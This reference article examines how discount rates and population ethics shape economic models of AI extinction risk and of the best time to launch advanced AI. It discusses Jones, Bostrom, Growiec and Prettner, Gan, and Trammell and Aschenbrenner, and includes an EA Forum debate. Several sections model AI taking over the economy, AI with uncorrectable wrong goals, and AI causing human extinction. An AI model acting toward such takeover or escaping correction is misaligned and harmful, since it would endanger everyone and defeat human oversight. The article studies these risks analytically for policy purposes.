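Someone who gives little weight to people in the year 3000 may be discounting by date, which reduces the weight of everyone's later welfare at the rate ρ. They may instead give extra weight to people alive now, however long those people live. Or they may hold a person-affecting view and give no weight to people whose existence depends on our choice. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this last view as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

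These views often support similar policies because the people alive today will die over the coming decades. Beard and Kaczmarek note that about 0.8 percent of people die each year. A planner who cared only about people alive today would therefore, at first, give each year about 0.8 percent less weight than the year before, much like a planner with a ρ of 0.8 percent.

The resemblance would disappear if people alive today could live for 1,000 years. The table shows the weight of one year of welfare on each view, assuming a ρ of 1 percent and a tenfold bonus for the living on the view that favours them.

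| View | Living person, 10 years from now | Living person, 900 years from now | Person whose birth depends on our choice, 50 years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discounting by date | 0.905 | 0.0001 | 0.607 |
| Extra weight for the living | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Person-affecting view | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Discounting by date gives the unborn person's year about 5,000 times as much weight as the living person's distant year. The two views that favour existing people give the living person's year more weight.

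Discounting later welfare weakens the argument that AI should arrive quickly because it might cure ageing. At a ρ of 1 percent per year, a life lasting another 1,000 years is worth 100 years of present welfare, and one lasting another 100 years is worth 63, so ten times as many years are worth only 58 percent more. An advocate of speed who uses a high ρ to dismiss distant generations must also give little weight to most of what AI might do for people alive today.

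The views can also lead to different conclusions when the dates are the same. The economist Partha Dasgupta describes a choice between saving a dying person, who would then have 50 more happy years, and letting that person die and creating someone else who would have the same 50 years. Discounting by date gives both options the same value. Many people feel that saving the existing person is better, and either of the other two views can explain why.

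The person-affecting view has its own awkward consequence, which is that a policy could leave everyone poor and sick in a few centuries without wronging any of them. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so everyone alive by then may owe their existence to the policy, and the strict version of the view doesn't count such people. It also treats human extinction as only the loss of the people now alive. Nick Bostrom has calculated launch dates for advanced AI by counting only existing people. A milder version gives possible people some weight, but less than existing ones.

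### The argument about a ten-million-year pause

These distinctions help clarify an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. In November 2024, a user called Eevee🔹 asked for objections to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI systems (*What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*). Matthew Barnett replied that a five-year delay would not be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points. He argued that even slight discounting would rule it out, and that some discounting is sensible because the future is hard to predict.

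Another user, Matrice Jacobine, answered with a passage from *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's essay on what is lost by delaying space colonisation. Bostrom reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Barnett refused to take the figure literally, though he suspected from the votes against his comments that a fair number of readers did. He thought even people who care mainly about the distant future should use a discount rate above zero.

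Oliver Habryka objected that any fixed rate gives absurd results over long periods. At 0.47 percent a year, a civilisation 10,000 years away has less than a billion-billionth of its full weight. People living 10,000 years ago should then have accepted a slightly better meal in exchange for our never existing. David Manheim called this "candy bar extinction". If a candy bar is worth one extra hour of good life to one person, then at a ρ of 1 percent it is worth more than preventing the extinction of eight billion people more than about 3,600 years from now.

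A simple calculation shows how the two absurdities are connected. Suppose a delay of D years postpones everything of value by D years. If we ignore what happens in the meantime, the delay multiplies the value of the future by exp(−ρD). When the initial risk is low, reducing it by Δp is therefore worth a delay of up to about Δp/ρ years.

| ρ | Longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point less risk | Weight of a year of welfare 10,000 years from now |
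|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 0.00005 |
| 0.01% | 100 years | 0.37 |
| 0.0000001% | 10 million years | 0.99999 |

Barnett was right about his own example. Any ρ above 0.0002 percent rules out a five-year delay that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, and at that rate people 10,000 years away keep 98 percent of their weight. But ruling out a ten-year delay that cuts the risk by a whole percentage point takes a ρ above 0.1 percent, and at that rate the same people count for almost nothing. No constant rate can rule out the longer delay and still give people that far away substantial weight.

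Barnett then granted a decent case for abandoning fixed discount rates. He suggested a rate that rises with the pace of change until human-level AI arrives and falls later as progress slows, and Habryka said this was roughly what he would propose within a discounting framework. This compromise settles less than it seems to, because if ρ is 1 percent for a century and zero for the following billion years, nearly all the years at stake have the same weight, and one percentage point of risk is again worth about ten million years of delay.

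So a defender of discounting has to give up either the constant rate or the belief that distant civilisations matter much. Someone who keeps ρ at zero and still finds the long pause absurd has to reject another of Bostrom's premises: that possible people count as much as existing ones, that the reduction in risk secures the distant future, or that we should do whatever produces the largest total value. Some people accept very long delays. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested a pause of perhaps a million years.

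Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, rests the case mainly on people alive today. Barnett argues that a ten-year delay that cut extinction risk by one percentage point would not be worth it, because nearly a billion people would die who might otherwise have been saved by medical advances, but that a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten points clearly would be. Both judgments follow from counting living people equally, without discounting. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk by one point prevents 80 million expected deaths, far fewer than the ten-year delay would cause, while cutting it by ten points prevents 800 million, far more than a one-year delay could cause. This arithmetic assumes that AI would prevent most of the deaths Barnett attributes to delay.

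Barnett also argues that nobody can predict the effects of a delay over billions of years. Uncertainty alone does not remove the case for a long pause. Even if reducing the risk had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of securing the next billion years, a reduction of one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years at ρ = 0. Barnett needs the stronger claim that the very distant effects roughly cancel out. He supports it by arguing that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so the distant future would not be empty. This supports his claim only if their lives would be worth about as much as the human lives they replaced.

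## How does the discount rate change the extinction risk worth accepting for AI's benefits?

Barnett's comparison of deaths prevented with deaths caused needs no discount rate, because it counts only people alive today. In the simpler of Jones's two models, the planner counts everyone who will ever live, and the discount rate still makes no difference.

### A model in which the discount rate cancels

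The planner in this model decides how long to run an advanced AI system. Each year of running it raises consumption per person at the rate g and carries an extinction hazard h. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. After a run of T years, either everyone is dead or N people consume c = c₀ exp(gT) for ever. Expected welfare is the chance of survival times the value of that endless flow:

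exp(−hT) × N u(c)/ρ

Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as the expected loss of life is smaller than the gain from extra consumption:

h × (N/ρ) × u(c) < g × (N/ρ) × c u′(c)

The factor N/ρ multiplies both the loss from extinction and the value of being permanently richer, so it cancels. Halving the discount rate ρ doubles both. The planner should therefore run the AI until v(c) = g/h, where v(c) = u(c)/(c u′(c)) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption.

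Today v is about 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the planner should keep using AI until v reaches 10. This happens sooner when γ is high, because v then rises faster with consumption.

| γ | Best length of run | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If the hazard is 2 percent, g/h is only 5, and the planner should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both hazard figures to illustrate the trade-off. All these results are the same whether ρ is 0.1 percent or 5 percent.

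The cancellation assumes that the economy would not grow without AI. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Tom Houlden, 2024), a guide for non-economists to Jones's paper, adds 2 percent growth without AI and spreads the risk over time. With γ close to 1, the optimal time to run AI then falls from 37 years to 15.

The answer also depends on ρ if the AI's effects still arrive at once but consumption then grows at an ordinary rate g₀. With γ = 1, the planner should stop when v reaches g/h − g₀/ρ. At 2 percent ordinary growth, the planner should run the AI for 30 years if ρ is 2 percent, 20 years if ρ is 1 percent, and not at all if ρ is 0.5 percent. A patient planner has more to lose from extinction because growth keeps making later years better, while an extra year of AI adds the same amount of welfare to every later year.

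A general rule lies behind this. Let w₀(t) be everyone's welfare in year t without AI, and w₁(t) their welfare if AI succeeds. The share of that year's welfare that people owe to AI is

1 − w₀(t)/w₁(t).

The risk cutoff p* is the average of this share over all years, with each year weighted by exp(−ρt) w₁(t). Lowering ρ gives later years more weight, so it raises the cutoff if AI's share grows over time, lowers it if the share shrinks, and does not change it if the share stays constant.

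### Riches without longer lives

Jones's richer model is the gamble described at the start of this report. Jones also considers a singularity, in which a successful AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

With γ = 2, welfare today is 6 out of a possible 7. A singularity closes this gap immediately. Ordinary growth of 2 percent also closes it, but slowly. The gap in year t is exp(−0.02t), which halves about every 35 years. The share of welfare that AI adds therefore starts at one-seventh and shrinks towards zero, so a patient planner, who gives more weight to later years, should accept less extinction risk.

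If AI does not affect death rates, the cutoff for a singularity is

p* = [1/(1 + (γ − 1)v)] × [1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/R)].

Here v is 6, its value today, and R is the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m, which is ρ minus population growth (the birth rate b minus the death rate m). The first factor is the share of the maximum welfare that people lack today, which is one-seventh when γ = 2. The second factor reduces that share because ordinary growth would eventually supply most of the missing welfare.

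| R | Cutoff for a singularity (γ = 2) | Cutoff for 10% growth (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Even a planner with R = 0 would value the singularity at only about eight years of present welfare per person, because ordinary growth eventually catches up. Survival has unlimited value to this planner, so the highest extinction risk worth accepting falls to zero.

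Extreme impatience also makes the planner cautious when AI brings fast growth rather than a singularity. The extinction risk cutoff for 10 percent growth peaks when R is about 5 percent and falls to 3.8 percent when R is 20 percent. A planner that impatient gives little weight to the years when the growth would bring its benefits.

The curvature of utility, γ, matters more than either effect. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption gives infinite welfare, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a γ above 1. With γ at 1.01, the cutoff for a singularity is still 93 percent at R = 2 percent and 91 percent at R = 0.55 percent.

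### Longer lives reverse the result

In the variant where AI also halves the 1 percent death rate, greater patience raises the cutoff instead of lowering it. With γ = 2 and a singularity, lowering ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent raises the cutoff from 30.4 percent to 91.2 percent. With γ = 3, it rises from 26.9 percent to 91.0 percent.

A planner with a low discount rate will accept a large extinction risk to halve the death rate. A constant flow of welfare is worth 1/R times its yearly amount, where R is the discount rate, and halving the death rate takes half a percentage point off R. Cutting R from 2 percent to 1.5 percent raises the value of the future by a third, while cutting it from 0.55 percent to 0.05 percent makes the future worth eleven times as much.

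ρ − b is negative when the birth rate is higher than ρ. For example, if ρ is 0 and the birth rate is 0.45 percent, the population would halve every 126 years without AI and be almost stable with it. If ρ is 0.55 percent and the birth rate is 1 percent, the population would be stable without AI and grow by 0.5 percent a year forever with it. In both cases ρ − b is −0.45 percent and the cutoff is the same.

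One objection is that the planner is mostly gaining extra people rather than longer lives, because a difference of half a percentage point in annual population growth makes the population about 150 times larger after a thousand years.

Jones replies with a different example, in which the same number of people are born every year, each lives for a fixed time, and the planner does not discount. Doubling everyone's lifespan eventually doubles the population, which then stops growing. Total welfare also doubles, so a utilitarian planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

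The reply shows that large risks can pass the test without permanent population growth. But 50 percent is much lower than 91 percent, and an example with no discounting cannot show how the cutoff changes with ρ. The next table shows this for a singularity with γ = 2, in a world where birth and death rates would both be 1 percent a year without AI.

| ρ | Birth rate stays fixed, as in Jones's model | Number of births stays fixed | Number of births stays fixed, and ordinary medicine also halves the death rate after 100 years |
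|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| 2% | 30.4% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| 1% | 52.4% | 28.6% | 19.4% |
| 0.55% | 91.2% | 34.3% | 15.8% |
| 0.1% | any risk short of certainty | 45.8% | 4.7% |

With a fixed number of births, a lower discount rate still raises the highest extinction risk worth accepting, as Jones finds, but by much less. That risk never exceeds 50 percent.

The last column tests a more important assumption by Jones, that without AI consumption would grow forever but the death rate would always be 1 percent. If ordinary medicine would lengthen lives by as much a century later, AI's advantage is temporary, and a very patient planner becomes cautious again. The case for accepting a large risk on behalf of future generations therefore requires AI to deliver something that humanity would otherwise never get, or would get only after a very long time.

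The 91 percent figure comes from the 2023 working paper. In a 2025 summary of the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones puts the acceptable risk at about 25 percent for γ = 3 when AI halves the death rate. He says this holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero.

Houlden describes a version of the model that explains the lower number. In it, people discount their own later years at one rate, and the planner discounts later generations at another. If people discount their own future at 1 percent and the death rate is 1 percent, a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of present welfare. Cutting the death rate to 0.5 percent raises that to 67 years. If utility has a ceiling and the planner weighs all generations equally, the cutoff is 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent. Every generation gains in the same proportion, so giving later ones more weight does not push the cutoff towards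 100 percent.

This version also has a better moral basis, because the planner uses people's impatience about their own lives only to judge how much they would value living longer.

### When extinction comes after the boom

In Jones's models, the danger comes at launch and the benefits follow. Growiec and Prettner also consider the reverse order. In their scenario, AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and consumption grows at 30 percent a year, but everyone dies in year T. Without the takeover, growth is 1.75 percent and humanity survives. They calculate how late extinction must come for the planner to prefer the takeover.

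| ρ | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 years | 118 years | 225 years |
| 3% | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| 1% | 85 years | 613 years | 1,186 years |
| 0.2% | 267 years | 3,567 years | 6,551 years |

At a discount rate (ρ) of 3 percent, the years after year 196 hold only about 0.28 percent of the value of a constant future. With γ = 1.5, faster growth is worth about that much, so the planner is indifferent between forgoing that growth and accepting it with extinction in year 196. As ρ falls, the lost years count for more, and the earliest acceptable extinction date becomes centuries later. At ρ = 0, no date is late enough, because the endless future has unlimited value.

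The γ = 1 column shows how little weight discounting by date can give to the futures of people already alive. At a 3 percent discount rate, the planner accepts the certain death of everyone 42 years after the takeover, when most of today's children would still be middle-aged.

Growiec and Prettner also ask what chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept for the same growth. They write that a more patient population accepts a higher risk. Their results show this for γ = 1, where lowering ρ from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the cutoff from 34 to 88 percent. Welfare has no ceiling in that case, so AI's share keeps growing as the two economies move apart. But for γ = 1.5, which they consider more realistic, the cutoff falls from about 0.28 percent at a ρ of 5 or 3 percent to 0.08 percent at 0.2 percent.

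The effect of patience is clearer when the danger is delayed. Suppose AI starts out safe but cannot be corrected if its goals turn out to be wrong, and that such a failure would kill everyone after 50 years. With γ = 1.5 and a negligible immediate risk, the planner accepts a 3.3 percent chance of this failure at a ρ of 5 percent, 1.2 percent at 3 percent, and less than 0.1 percent at 0.2 percent. The impatient planner accepts more risk because it gives the boom nearly full weight and heavily discounts the later disaster.

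These cutoffs are far lower than Jones's, mainly because of where Growiec and Prettner set the zero point for welfare. Their figures fit the model only if people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which means subsistence is one dollar a year if average consumption is $47,000. With γ = 1.5, welfare today is already 99.5 percent of its maximum, so even a perfect AI can add almost nothing to it.

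At a ρ of 3 percent, assuming a subsistence level of $1,000 a year, or just under $3 a day, raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 0.28 percent to about 9 percent and moves the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction from 196 years away to 81. This changes the immediate cutoff about thirtyfold, while varying ρ between 0.2 and 5 percent changes it less than fourfold. The finding that a planner with γ above 1 should tolerate almost no risk is therefore much less secure than the finding about how patience affects delayed extinction.

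Even a planner who would accept a high risk of extinction to get AI should want to reduce that risk. With γ = 1 and a ρ of 3 percent, Growiec and Prettner's planner would launch AI at a 45 percent risk of extinction if the only alternative were no AI. The same planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk. The cutoff is the highest risk at which the planner still prefers AI to no AI, so removing a risk below it can still be worth a large sacrifice.

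### A danger only a few years away

Recent forecasts make it hard to treat extinction from AI as a distant problem that any ordinary discount rate would shrink. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

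These are dates for what AI can do, and extinction need not follow soon after, or at all. But if the main risk comes with the launch of such systems, ρ matters almost entirely through the value it gives to welfare after the launch, and discounting over the years before it hardly matters. A year of welfare three years from now keeps 99.7 percent of its weight at a ρ of 0.1 percent and 86 percent at 5 percent. A constant flow of welfare from that date onwards, valued as of that date, is worth 1,000 years of welfare at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one.

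If the launch date is fixed, the wait before launch doesn't affect the risk cutoff. Everything before the launch is the same whether or not the planner goes ahead, and the wait discounts later gains and losses by the same factor. The wait can matter when the planner may choose the launch date, or must pay for safety now to prevent a loss later. Even then, at a ρ of 5 percent, a three-year wait would reduce the benefit of preventing an extinction by only 14 percent.

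## Does more patience mean a longer delay before launching advanced AI?

A more patient planner, who cares more about the distant future, may or may not wait longer to launch advanced AI, depending on what AI offers and how quickly research makes it safer. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but in the meantime people go on dying, other dangers remain, and everyone waits longer for whatever benefits AI might bring.

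### A model of when to launch

The derivation and the two worked cases below are this reference's own illustration. Suppose that launching AI today would carry a one-off risk p₀ of killing everyone, and that safety research lowers this risk at a steady yearly rate s. After a delay of T years, the launch risk is

p(T) = p₀ exp(−sT).

With s = 0.1, the risk halves about every seven years. Before launch, the yearly hazard is h. After a successful launch it drops to h₁, and each year of life is q times as good as a year now. Expected welfare, measured in years of present-day life, is

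V(T) = [1 − exp(−(ρ + h)T)]/(ρ + h) + exp(−(ρ + h)T) × (1 − p(T)) × C, where C = q/(ρ + h₁).

The first term is the value of life before launch. The second is C, the value of life after a successful launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and reduced to account for the delay and the chance of dying before launch.

Now suppose the planner waits slightly longer. Per year of extra waiting, people gain one year of present-day life, and the lower launch risk adds s × p × C. Against that, the expected benefit of launching shrinks at the rate ρ + h, because it comes later and fewer people survive to enjoy it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

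1 + s p C > (ρ + h)(1 − p) C.

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = [(ρ + h) − (ρ + h₁)/q]/(s + ρ + h).

If the risk today is already below p*, the planner should launch at once. Otherwise the best delay is (1/s) × ln(p₀/p*), so a lower p* means a longer wait. Bostrom (2026) reaches an algebraically equivalent formula in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

### Why patience can work in either direction

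The formula is a weighted average of two simpler cutoffs. A planner with ρ = 0 would launch at any risk below (h − h₁/q)/(s + h). A planner with no patience at all, who cares only about the next moment, would launch at any risk below 1 − 1/q, because launching improves that moment if (1 − p) × q is greater than 1. As ρ rises from zero, p* moves steadily from the first cutoff towards the second.

If life after launch is longer but no better, q = 1 and the impatient cutoff is zero. The extra years would come decades from now, when today's people would otherwise have died, but the launch could kill them immediately. Someone who cares little about later decades has no reason to take that risk. If life after launch is twice as good, the impatient cutoff is 50 percent, because the improvement begins immediately and people go without it for every year of delay.

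A higher ρ therefore shortens the delay if

q > 1 + (h − h₁)/s,

and lengthens it if q is below that value. At exactly that value, ρ makes no difference. The condition does not contain ρ, so raising ρ from 0 to 1 percent moves the launch date in the same direction as raising it from 4 to 5 percent.

### Two planners with different hazards

One planner counts only people alive today. Bostrom puts their average remaining life at 40 years without advanced AI and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. So h = 1/40 and h₁ = 1/1,400.

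Another planner counts only extinction as a loss. Births replace ordinary deaths and keep the population constant, so this planner loses nothing when one generation gives way to the next. The table assumes an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year before launch and 0.01 percent after, s = 0.1, and a launch risk today of 50 percent.

| Planner counts | q | Launch risk at ρ = 0 | Delay at ρ = 0 | Launch risk at ρ = 3% | Delay at ρ = 3% |
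|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 16% | 11.6 years |
| People alive today | 2 | 20% | 9.3 years | 26% | 6.7 years |
| Extinction only | 1 | 0.9% | 40 years | 0.7% | 43 years |
| Extinction only | 2 | 0.9% | 40 years | 12% | 14 years |

For people alive today, impatience favours an earlier launch only once life after launch is 1.24 times as good as life now. For the planner who counts only extinction, the threshold is 1.009, so almost any improvement in the quality of life is enough. That patience means waiting longer is therefore close to right for someone mainly concerned with humanity's survival, but it can be wrong for someone who mainly wants today's people to live longer.

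The two planners disagree so much at ρ = 0 because they face different hazards before launch. Waiting forty years would take up most of the remaining lives of people alive today, but it would expose humanity to only about a 4 percent chance of extinction from other causes. If life after launch is twice as good, discounting at 3 percent narrows the gap between their delays from about 30 years to about 7, because both planners want the better life to begin soon. The gap hardly changes if life after launch is no better.

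The delay also depends on the starting risk. If that risk is 10 percent instead of 50 and q = 2, the planner who counts only extinction launches immediately when ρ is 3 percent and waits 24 years when ρ is 0.

### Being able to wait changes what patience recommends

With s = 0, waiting adds no safety, and the formula for p* reduces to the yes-or-no risk cutoff from the previous section. The planner who counts only extinction, with q = 2, would accept a launch risk of 95 percent at ρ = 0 and 51 percent at ρ = 3 percent. With s = 0.1, the same planner would launch at a risk of 0.9 percent at ρ = 0 and 12 percent at ρ = 3 percent.

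So the option to wait greatly lowers the acceptable risk and also reverses the effect of ρ. If the only alternative to launching now is never launching, a patient planner accepts more risk than an impatient one, because a successful AI would make humanity last ten times as long as the thousand years expected without it. If safety research works, a patient planner accepts less risk, because waiting a few decades makes the launch much safer and the planner loses very little by the delay.

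Once waiting is possible, the quality of life after launch, q, has a limited influence on p*. However large q becomes, p* cannot exceed (ρ + h)/(s + ρ + h). For people alive today, that ceiling is 20 percent at ρ = 0 and 35 percent at ρ = 3 percent. The ceiling exists because an extremely good future is a reason to launch both quickly and safely, and past a certain point, making that future better strengthens both reasons equally.

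### What Bostrom's calculations add

Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting for a better surgeon makes sense, but not for so long that the patient dies of the disease first. He also notes that discounting favors a later launch when AI only lengthens life, but an earlier one when AI also makes life sufficiently better.

The next table shows best delays, in years, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The two entries for q = 2 at ρ = 0 come from the formula above.

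| Launch risk today | Yearly fall in launch risk | q | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1 | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 2 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 80% | 1% | 1 | 14.3 | 49.7 | 75.8 | 102.5 |
| 80% | 1% | 2 | 12.8 | 21.9 | 27.1 | 31.4 |

In the last row, a higher ρ lengthens the delay even though life after launch is twice as good, because of the sign condition. For impatience to favour an earlier launch, life after launch has to be only 1.23 times as good if the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, but 3.4 times as good if it falls by 1 percent a year. So people who agree about how good the future could be may still disagree about whether discounting lengthens or shortens the delay, if they disagree about how fast safety research reduces the risk.

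ρ also matters more when progress is slow. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and halves every year, the best delay with q = 1 is 3.9 years at ρ = 0 and 4.0 years at ρ = 5 percent. If the risk falls by only 0.1 percent a year, Bostrom's planner launches immediately at ρ = 1.5 percent but waits 142 years at 3 percent and 448 years at 5 percent. These long delays are hard to take literally, since they depend on nothing else about medicine or technology changing for centuries.

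A medical breakthrough alone could change the answer. Bostrom considers one that gives people the low death rate before AI arrives. In the timing model with s = 0.1, q = 2 and a 50 percent starting risk, it lengthens the best delay for people alive today from 9 years to 49 at ρ = 0, and from 7 years to 14 at ρ = 3 percent. People who expect to live for centuries have reason to wait at least as long as the planner who counts only extinction. The case for hurrying on behalf of the living depends on their otherwise dying soon, so anything other than AI that keeps them alive weakens it.

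Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch, and to slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, the launch risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. With a starting risk of 50 percent, ρ = 3 percent and q = 2, the best pause is 1.3 years, which ends when the rate drops to 5 percent.

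The formula for p* shows roughly why. After 1.3 years the risk is about 26 percent. While the risk is falling at 25 percent a year, p* is only about 12 percent, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk is falling at only 5 percent a year, p* rises to about 37 percent, and the planner launches. Bostrom's version also assumes that extra years of life matter less to people who already expect many, which changes the numbers slightly. His slogan for the policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning build the system quickly, then pause before releasing it.

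That advice works only if someone can pause at the end. If competition would force an immediate release, hurrying through the earlier stage would give up years of safety research without gaining the rapid progress that was supposed to follow. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong, such as research moving to less careful countries or a temporary ban becoming permanent.

### Are people alive today the right people to count?

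Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that this restriction accounts for much of the paper's result, and that an author is still responsible for choosing which half of the question to publish first. The table of two planners supports the first part of the objection. With q = 2 and ρ = 0, adding future generations lengthens the best delay from about 9 years to 40, a larger change than any from varying ρ between 0 and 3 percent.

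Haggstrom also points to cases in which Bostrom's model recommends an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk of extinction. In those cases, waiting would do little or nothing to reduce the risk. If the risk instead falls by 10 percent a year and ρ = 0, the model recommends waiting 15.5 years, by which time the risk is below 20 percent.

His other complaint is about consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and Bostrom's paper does not account for what they want or whether they agree to the gamble. No value of ρ can resolve this complaint, because calculating what would be good for people does not establish that someone may impose it on them. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom replies that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct,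 but thinks it might be part of a more plausible view.

### Earlier models of delay

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a simpler timing model, in which the planner cares only about whether humanity survives. The best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of a successful launch equals the background hazard rate, h. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the planner should launch when it reaches h/(0.1 + h), or about 1 percent when h is 0.1 percent a year. The model has no discount rate, but its answer is close to that of the patient planner above, who also treats almost everything before launch as unimportant.

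If different people face different hazards, the model implies that publishing a safety technique could increase the chance of extinction, at least compared with a world in which nobody launched until the risk reached 1 percent. A government that feared destruction in a war might put its own hazard at 1 percent a year, and would launch at a risk of about 9 percent. Suppose a technique cuts the launch risk from 15 percent to 5 percent. The government would now launch, although humanity as a whole should still wait.

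In Houlden's extension of Jones's model, a planner can pause AI for six months before getting 30 percent growth. Without a pause, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year it runs. If the pause lowers that risk by a twentieth, it raises total welfare only when both γ and the discount rate are low. If it lowers the risk by a tenth and γ is low, the pause can also be worthwhile at a higher discount rate. A lower rate favours waiting here because AI's benefit is a richer life that starts soon after launch, as in the timing model when q is high.

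### What if there is only a year to spare?

Delays of 10 or 40 years may be far longer than any government or company can achieve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a laboratory that can fall at most 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. The limit is based on an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Gan's laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. It could use the year of delay to put all its computing power into safety, then repeat the original development path. Computing power quadruples in that year, so repeating the path takes an eighth of the laboratory's computers instead of half, and it can use much of the rest for more safety work. In Gan's scenario, a version of this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent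 at full speed to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

The scenario assumes that safety research with all the computing power would halve the danger every 2.9 months, so s = 2.9 in the timing model. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and q = 2, the best delay for people alive today would be 17 months at ρ = 0 and 15 months at ρ = 3 percent. For the planner who counts only extinction, it would be 31 and 19 months at the same rates. All four delays exceed 12 months, so the planners would use the whole year whichever of the two discount rates they used.

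The speed of safety research, s, is much less certain than this calculation might suggest. Nobody has measured it, and Gan fits it to the AI Futures Project's judgements. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as in the scenario, no policy could both meet the deadline and stay within Gan's limit on monthly danger. Better evidence about s would therefore often be more useful to a planner than a more precise value of ρ.

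### When slower progress is more dangerous

Gan separates the danger of using a powerful AI model from the danger of creating a stronger one. Slowing down leaves people exposed to the existing model for longer, while the danger of each advance stays the same unless researchers use the extra time to reduce it. The distinction also matters for other technologies, since nuclear weapons and engineered diseases might destroy humanity while it waits for safer AI.

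In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stopping progress is not safe if any risky technology already exists. Faster development can bring protective technologies sooner and make people rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

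Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version starts with a model in which the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. A stage with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds about 2 percent to total risk if it lasts 20 years, and about 1 percent if it lasts 10. If humanity stays at that stage forever, catastrophe is eventually certain, however small the yearly hazard.

In symbols, let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. Total risk is

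X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

and the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−X). A higher speed reduces X whenever X is finite. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of speed cannot change that. A permanent increase in speed sometimes can, because it may make X finite and so give humanity a chance of surviving for ever. There is no ρ in this calculation because it adds up danger, not welfare.

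The discount rate enters when a planner can pay for safety. In the next version of the model, the planner keeps a share x of potential consumption and gives up the rest to reduce the hazard, which equals δ̄A^α x^β. Here δ̄, α and β are fixed numbers, with β greater than α so that safety measures can keep up with new dangers. The planner gives up consumption until the last unit given up costs as much welfare as the safety it buys is worth. Once it is worth giving up anything at all, the best share to keep is

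x = (δ̄ β A^(α+γ−1) v)^(−1/(β+γ−1)),

where v is the expected discounted welfare of everyone from then on. When γ is above 1, v can never exceed 1/(ρ(γ − 1)), and it approaches that limit as people become very rich.

A lower ρ therefore makes people willing to give up more consumption for safety. With the 2024 version's values of α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, halving ρ eventually doubles v. The planner then keeps 24 percent less for consumption, and the hazard is 43 percent lower. Greater wealth also lowers the hazard. Doubling the level of technology, with v unchanged, lets people consume 32 percent more and still lowers the hazard by 13 percent, because they put so much of the gain into safety. A rich, impatient society may therefore take as much care as a poor, patient one.

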